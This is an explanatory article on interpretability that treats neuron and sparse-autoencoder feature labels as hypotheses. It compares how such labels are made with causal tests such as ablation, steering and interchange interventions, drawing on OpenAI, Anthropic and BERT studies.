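# Treating neuron and feature labels as hypotheses that need causal tests

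## What is a neuron or feature label, and how is one produced?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, give these parts short descriptions called labels. For example, they might label a neuron that becomes active on pictures of curved lines a "curve detector". They also label features, which are directions in a layer's space of activations that they treat as single units of meaning. People wrote the early labels by hand, but language models now generate millions of them.

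One such label, "Arabic script", belongs to a feature that researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found in a very small language model. A reader could take the label to mean three separate things:

- The feature fires on all text in Arabic script (sensitivity).
- It fires on nothing else (specificity).
- The model uses the feature to handle Arabic script, so that changing the feature changes the output accordingly (use).

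In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) separately tested whether a feature labeled as Arabic script fired only on Arabic script, whether it fired on all of it, and whether it affected the model's output. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation passed 5. The feature missed some Arabic script, such as the prefix "al-" (the Arabic definite article), on which a different Arabic feature fired. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with an independent score for Arabic script. When the team set the feature to zero on Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed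 value, the model generated text that matched the label.

Few labels have this much evidence behind them. The team chose this feature partly because Unicode identifies Arabic characters unambiguously, which gave them a standard to check the label against. No comparable standard exists for text about fantasy games, for example.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) formalized the claims of sensitivity, specificity and use to audit a large set of automatic labels, most of which did badly. A label E describes a set S of strings. Sensitivity and specificity together require that, for every input q in a test set, the neuron's activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to S. The use claim requires the neuron to be a causal mediator. If an experimenter copies its activation from one input into the model's run on another,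 the output should change as though the concept had changed.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) applies the distinction between encoded and used information to single neurons, and finds that the two overlap but are not the same. A neuron encodes a property if an observer can recover the property from its activation, but the model uses that information only if modifying the neuron changes what the model predicts about the property. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual language model by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Two of their ranking methods relied on a probe, a small classifier trained to read the attribute off the activations, and another compared average activations between, for example, singular and plural words. The simple comparison did not excel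 when scored by probe accuracy, but modifying the top neurons from each ranking showed that it had picked more of the neurons the model was using.

### Names made by hand

Researchers usually base a label on a unit's top-activating examples. They run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every token or image patch, and look for what the ten or twenty highest-activating examples have in common. This is easy and often suggestive. But the list contains only inputs on which the unit fired, so it cannot reveal instances of the concept that the unit misses. It shows how specific the unit is to the concept only at the top of the activation range, and it doesn't show whether or how the rest of the network uses the unit.

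The best-known hand-made names rest on several kinds of evidence. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits series on the image classifier InceptionV1 with the essay *Zoom In*. Their main example was a family of neurons they called curve detectors, and they gave seven arguments for the name. For the first two, they optimised images from scratch to excite the neurons, which produced curves, and looked at photographs that excited the neurons strongly and moderately. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves with different orientations and backgrounds, and rotated photographs to show that as one neuron's response weakened, the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. The other three arguments came from the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. The incoming weights formed a readable procedure for finding curves, the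 outgoing weights led to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and a replica with weights set by hand behaved much like the original.

In the follow-up article *Curve Detectors*, many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of these neurons showed clocks, so a labeller with only those photographs might well have written "clocks". Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his groups separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron fired. Simple drawings of curves, containing no clocks, raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

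The article claims "causality" for the label, by which it means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. What the neuron does for the rest of the network is a separate question. *Zoom In* relied on the outgoing weights to answer it, and none of its seven arguments involved switching the neuron off and checking whether the classifier's answer changed.

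Olah and colleagues also reported neurons that no short name fits, which they called polysemantic. One of them responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which rules out some subtle property that cats and cars share. They considered polysemantic neurons a serious obstacle because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

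### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Zoom In* describes a case that suggests why a network might use one neuron for unrelated things, such as cats and cars. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars by detecting windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs fewer neurons.

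A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced this in small networks trained on artificial data. The networks could do it when each feature was sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Since the features' directions overlap slightly, reading out one feature also picks up traces of the others, which is called interference.

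Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks that could not use superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help predict the next token, and four equally likely situations A, B, C and D each call for a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

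The team's remedy was to leave the network as it was and look for better units inside it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations x of a layer as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation, and b is a constant offset. This half of the SAE is the decoder. The encoder computes the feature activations:

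fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

W is a learned matrix, c is another offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero on any given input. The Anthropic team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons.

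The features were much easier to label than the neurons. One author rated both without knowing which was which, on a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. This is good evidence that features have cleaner activation patterns, but it doesn't show that the model uses them, because an SAE learns only from activations and not from their effects on the model's output. A feature could in theory reflect a regularity in the training text that plays no part in the output, which is why the team ran separate interventions on features such as the one for Arabic script.

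### OpenAI's automatic labels

Hand labelling does not scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023 OpenAI handed the job to GPT-4, then its strongest model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the procedure in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*:

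1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and keep the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activations, and have it write a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a test text without seeing the real values.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

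The choice of test text affects the score a good deal. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. According to Huang and colleagues, the mixture for the published labels was five of each. A label can score well on such a test if it separates the neuron's strongest activations from near-zero ones, even if it is wrong about everything in between.

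OpenAI's researchers also devised a score based on intervention. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, ran the rest of GPT-2 XL, and measured how much its predictions changed. They compared this with the change when they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. Because this procedure took a lot of compute, they mostly used plain correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Even the intervention score measures only whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones, not whether the output changes in a way that fits the label.

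OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. It reported that over 1,000 explanations, well under one percent, scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. Human-written explanations were better than GPT-4's. Searching for explainable directions instead of single neurons raised the average score in one layer from 0.147 to 0.718. Some of that gain was inevitable because the search optimised the score itself, but the result fits the view that neurons are the wrong unit to explain.

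OpenAI acknowledged that its labels described a correlation between text and activation, so even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The labels also left out a neuron's downstream effects. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The top-activating examples, and hence the label, would look the same in both cases.

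### Labelling features by the million

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to SAE features a few months later, using Claude as both explainer and simulator. They drew examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the top examples. They also had Claude predict, from the explanation alone, which tokens a feature makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for chance. Anthropic later labelled features of its much larger model Claude 3 Sonnet in a similar way, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

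The cost then fell sharply. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) published an open pipeline that shows an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens per feature, at about $200 per million features. They replaced simulation with cheaper tests. In one, called "detection", a model reads the label and decides whether a whole passage would activate the feature. They also found that the way snippets are chosen always affects the label. Choosing the top examples produces specific labels that miss the weaker activations, while sampling evenly across the activation range can produce labels too broad to be informative.

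Most users now find labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where they can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the text of their explanations. Its labels depend on many small decisions. Lin and Chanin (2026) call the wording of the prompt and the choice of data to show the labelling model "vibes-based" in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the site's blog. They have experimented with a model that translates a feature's direction straight into text, without using examples. It sometimes gives reasonable labels, but they say they do not know why.

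In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested how well Neuronpedia's labels apply when the same content appears in a different language or alphabet. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. These features missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, since the selection favoured features that already worked in English. That selection does not explain the gap between the alphabets, and the labels give no indication of that gap.

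The basic recipe has changed little. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the typical pipeline as a sample of documents, a language model, and a description of 10 to 20 tokens. Much recent work tries to make the labeller more careful:

- *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets the model answer "Unlabelable" when the top sentences have no common thread.
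- *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a judge model reject features whose examples mix unrelated meanings.
- *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a dedicated explainer using feedback from real activations, on the grounds that ordinary labellers never find out whether they were right and so invent or overgeneralise.
- *Steering LLMs?* (2026) dispenses with free-form descriptions and matches each feature to the categories of an already labelled dataset.

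All of these improve the fit between a label and the inputs that activate the feature. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) class such labels as evidence of association, because a good label predicts when the feature activates but does not confirm its causal role. The inputs that activate a feature may not reveal its effect, even when that effect is simple. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, so a labeller that saw only those texts would have struggled to name it.

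## How can a label match its examples and still be wrong?

A label can describe all of a unit's top-activating examples correctly and still be wrong about the unit, because those examples are a small and unusual part of what makes it fire. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) at Google describe running into this problem when they looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, and changed the text they searched.

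### One neuron, three meanings

Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 of BERT's final layer activated most strongly on those asking what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. "Song titles" would have been a natural label. But in the same model, the neuron's top examples from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940 and talks about a football stadium in June 2006. Its top examples from novels described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

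To find out how common this was, the team used four corpora totaling 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT adds a special token to each sentence, and the team used the final layer's 768 numbers for that token as a summary of the sentence, called its embedding. A "neuron" in this study is one of those 768 numbers. For comparison, the team picked random directions in the embedding space and ranked the sentences by how far they lay along each one.

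Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 3 | 2 |
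| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 14 | 11 |

The patterns changed with the corpus, and the team counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average.

The result for random directions most undermines the usual way of labelling. There is no reason to expect a randomly chosen direction to stand for a concept, yet its top sentences looked meaningful about as often as a neuron's did. The patterns covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. So a coherent list of top examples is evidence that a neuron detects something only if it is more coherent than the lists that random directions produce. Because the samples are small, the comparison could have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions.

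A random direction can produce a pattern partly because each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. The four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, and a linear classifier could separate most of them. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus. In the Quora corpus, a few odd sentences also ranked highly for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing these outlying sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

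BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction. Sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves along it, whatever the starting point.
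- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, and a neuron's top examples may come from that cluster by accident.

They argue that annotators mostly pick up local concepts. If so, a neuron's top sentences should be about as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours. They measured how much these two distributions of distances overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but both values are low, so the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise "primarily" from local geometry is stronger than this evidence supports.

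The remaining cause is that annotators sometimes saw patterns that were not there. The annotator who reported the fewest patterns averaged 0.56 per set, and the one who reported the most averaged 1.6.

The team did find some global directions. They sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora. That is still far more than expected, since chance would almost never produce the same trend four times, but most of the apparent meanings did not carry over to every corpus.

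The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets but does not test any by intervention. It is also limited as evidence about neurons in general because the neurons it studies are coordinates of a sentence embedding. There is less reason to expect a model's concepts to line up with these coordinates than with units inside a layer that each apply a nonlinear function.

SAE features have a similar problem, although they were supposed to be better units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic labelling as features from trained models. One likely reason is that an untrained network still receives real text, so a feature can respond to a particular word even if the network has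 learned nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point to a related result, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. These results mean that a high average score should be compared with a random baseline, though they don't make any individual label false.

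### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Top examples can mislead even within a single corpus, because a unit's strongest activations may differ from its typical ones. The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found with an SAE of about 34 million features and described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge.

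To test the label on weaker activations as well, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. A score of 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text on which the feature fired, and 0 meant that it was irrelevant to the whole passage. The label fitted strong activations well but weaker ones less well, and at lower levels the feature also fired on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. The team suggested that activation size might represent the model's confidence, or that the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. They also suggested that other features might be interfering, that the SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

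They had more trouble measuring whether the feature fires on all text about the bridge, because it is hard to collect such text without bias. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In every version, the feature had a higher average activation than any other feature.

Anthropic's researchers also used the feature to steer the model. When they held it at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then put a steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. These results are causal evidence for the label, stronger than any in the BERT study, but they don't show what the feature does at ordinary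 strengths, because the intervention was far outside its normal range. Anthropic later called these experiments "qualitative" in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024).

In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi (2024) objected to the name. Aizi argued that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi estimated by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the activations, and compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The practical worry was that such labels could mislead developers who use features for monitoring. If a developer shuts a model down whenever a "code error" feature fires, and the feature also fires weakly on much else, there will be many false alarms. Raising the threshold to avoid them will let some real errors through.

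A commenter who had worked with Aizi replied that activations should count in proportion to their size, since removing small ones harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The suggested measure was

weighted share = (sum of activations on text about the bridge) / (sum of all activations)

Weighting activations by size can make a large difference. Suppose 10% of a feature's activations are on text about the bridge and have size 20, while the rest are on unrelated text and have size 1. The label then fits 10% of the activations by count but 69% by size. Neither of them calculated this figure for the real feature. The commenter also accepted that small activations matter somewhat and might contribute to other computations.

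The weighted share is the better guide to what the feature mostly contributes to the model, provided that larger activations have larger effects. Someone who sees that the feature is active and wants to know whether the text is about the bridge needs the unweighted share. For that reader, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature, when strongly active" would be a more accurate name. Templeton and colleagues noted that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity with little loss in the SAE's reconstruction quality, and Aizi suggested hiding activations below about half of a feature's maximum.

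Contrasting examples can also correct a label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which could have suggested the label "typos". It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and other invalid operations, where nothing was misspelt. They therefore labelled it as a feature for errors in code.

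### Scores that miss a wrong label

A numerical score ought to catch a label that is too broad or too narrow, but many of the scores in use cannot. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a small example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron fires on the dogs and the cat only. Let F be the set of pictures on which the neuron fires, and C the set that fits a proposed label. Then

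recall = |F ∩ C| / |F|

precision = |F ∩ C| / |C|

intersection over union = |F ∩ C| / |F ∪ C|

Recall here measures what share of the pictures that make the neuron fire also fit the label, which is specificity in the Arabic example. Precision measures what share of the pictures that fit the label make the neuron fire, which is sensitivity. Huang and colleagues also use recall and precision this way, but some papers swap them.

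| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot distinguish the label "pet" from the broader label "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from narrower labels such as "dog" or "cat". The weakness of recall matters more in practice because a common way to check a label is to show people the top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so they would have no reason to reject "animal".

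Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for the scores that measure how well a label fits a neuron. They started with the correct concept for a neuron and a list marking which inputs contain it. In the missing labels test, they randomly deleted about half of the positive entries, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive entries by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They counted a score as passing if it fell for more than 90% of neurons, both on real networks and in simulations.

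Only five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding extra labels never lowered recall. Most of the other failures came from rare concepts. Plain accuracy, for example, barely changes when almost no inputs contain the concept or activate the neuron.

The result also depends on how the test inputs are chosen. Correlation easily passed the extra labels test on a uniform sample, but failed it on an equal mixture of top-activating and random inputs, the kind of mixture used for OpenAI's explanation score. With that mixture, the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in real networks. The reason is clearest for a rare concept. If a label that is too broad wrongly covers an extra 0.2% of inputs, a random sample of 25 has only about a 5% chance of including any of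 them, so the broad label and the correct one will usually get the same score.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random text alone than on the mixture, but the SAE features still consistently beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. So the mixture can inflate the scores of individual labels without changing which method scores best.

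Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both checks is a minimum requirement for a score. Even a sound score usually covers one label at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only when two features are compared. In a user study reported in *DECODE* (2026), a participant compared a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with one that fired only on "state". Each explanation was faithful to its examples, but together they suggested that the "sta" feature covered every such word except "state", an arbitrary exception that no reader would guess from the label.

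### The same content in another language

A label can also fail because its examples come mostly from one language. Karne studied Neuronpedia labels using 300 sentences and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how often a feature with a content label failed to fire on another version of a sentence. The gap between Serbian and reworded English was widest at layer 53 of 62, the deepest layer with labels available.

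| Layer | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The two Serbian alphabets are indistinguishable at layer 16 and differ more in deeper layers. Karne found the same trend in two smaller Gemma models and with labels from a different labelling model. The amount of training text is a plausible explanation, though Karne could not test it directly. English makes up over 40% of recent web crawls, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, with most of the Serbian text probably in Latin letters.

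The features do carry some meaning across languages. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their active features, averaged over layers, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The miss rates may also overstate what the model loses in Serbian. Karne recorded activations only at the last token, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. A more general feature may also have fired in place of the missing one.

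Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept at all, so the label was already incomplete before the Serbian test. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired in English and Russian on a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners.

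## Do labelled neurons and features affect the model as their labels say?

Researchers test whether a label correctly describes a unit's effect on the output by changing the unit's activation while the model runs and comparing the result with an ordinary run. OpenAI's neuron labels mostly failed such tests. Labels for SAE features have done better, but many also fail, and the results depend on which intervention researchers use.

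### Three interventions

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For a neuron, the experimenter sets the activation to zero. For feature i of an SAE, they subtract its part of the layer's activations x and leave everything else alone:

x → x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

If the model uses the feature as the label suggests, setting the feature to zero should make the model worse at whatever the label describes. Mean-ablation instead sets the feature to its average activation.

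Steering pushes the activations along the feature's direction:

x → x + αmᵢdᵢ

Here mᵢ is usually the feature's highest observed activation, and α is the steering coefficient. Some experimenters instead hold the feature at a fixed value, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Either way, the output should move towards the labelled concept.

An interchange intervention copies a unit's activation from one run into another. The experimenter runs the model on a source input s, records the neuron's activation a(s), and then runs the model on a base input b with the neuron set to that value. The label passes if, for every pair of inputs,

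output(b, with a set to a(s)) = output(s)

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron has the label "years", and the model always completes the prompt correctly. The experimenter takes the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" and inserts it into the run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a form the model uses for this task. The test is demanding because the label has to predict the exact new answer.

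### OpenAI's best neuron labels

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project. They first checked the labels against activations. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the label.

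The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (precision), and 50% of the strings on which they fired fitted the labels (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired labels with random neurons, so the labels carried information. But OpenAI's own score didn't indicate which of these labels were better, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, so the score may still separate good labels from bad ones over its full range.

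Some of the errors suggest what the neurons were detecting. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes", fired about as strongly on words for large changes. For at least six of 100 labels that the team inspected by hand, the neuron likewise fired on the opposite of what the label described.

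A wrong label could score so well because OpenAI's five top-activating and five random excerpts seldom reveal a rare error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share n of the corpus does, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

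If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time, and the label could get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues instead drew their test strings from the label itself. Half of those strings would contain "2001", which would lower the precision to 0.5.

For the causal half of the audit, the team picked common concepts such as numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, and gave the model tasks that depend on them. In one, it had to convert miles to kilometres, and in another it had to name a country's capital. They used only inputs that GPT-2 XL already handled correctly, and made 256 pairs of base and source inputs for each task. They then ranked the neurons in three ways and applied interchange interventions to the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on:

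- at random
- by how confidently OpenAI's labels tied them to the concept
- by how closely their activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test inputs

On most tasks, choosing neurons by label did about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing them by labels about numbers did somewhat better than random, but far worse than choosing them by measured correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

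The correlation ranking had the advantage of drawing on the test inputs themselves, but it involved no intervention either. Activations can therefore contain useful evidence about a neuron's effect that OpenAI's labels failed to capture. Labelling individual neurons was also part of the problem, because even the best rankings needed hundreds of them. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as the label predicted, so no label for an individual neuron could have passed the test.

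### What a feature detects and what it promotes

Steering a single SAE feature can visibly change a model's output, but researchers still usually label features from the inputs that activate them. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. The feature promotes "war" in settings that call for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains both observations. Someone who saw only the activating text would probably label the feature "business competition" and not expect this effect.

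They proposed two ways to label a feature by its output. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by W, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · LayerNorm(dᵢ)

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step. A labelling model then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. Scoring the tokens takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out what later layers would do with the feature, and it works less well for features in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, intervenes on the model by holding the feature at a high value on 32 random snippets of text. It then gives the labelling model the tokens whose scores changed most.

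The team compared these labels with ordinary ones on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. For the output test, the team amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then repeated this with two random features. A judge model picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

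Labels from activating inputs generally did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, beating the best single method by 6% to 10% in Gemma 2. TokenChange had some advantage on the output test because the method and the test amplify the feature in much the same way, but VocabProj also did well without amplification.

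Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with business and war. For another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

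Steering a feature can also produce behaviour that is absent from its top examples. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer" for features in two models. Under steering, one model shifted into a contemplative voice and the other began to speak as a collective "we".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature plays both roles. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes, using the same projection as VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steered the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that the model then ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens,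 then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

One feature in Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score close to zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect on its concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

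Among 6,800 randomly chosen features in two sizes of Gemma 2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. A feature with a low input score may still have a clear trigger. The low score means only that the tokens that activate the feature differ from the tokens it promotes, as they would for a feature that fires just before the word "hair".

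### Choosing features to steer

If most features have little direct effect on the output, steering should improve when researchers leave those features out. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly. In AxBench, a judge model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, use of the concept and how well it follows the instructions. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

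| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, which is accurate relative to the earlier published figures. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the gain came from differences between the two set-ups, possibly the sample of instructions or noise in the judge's ratings.

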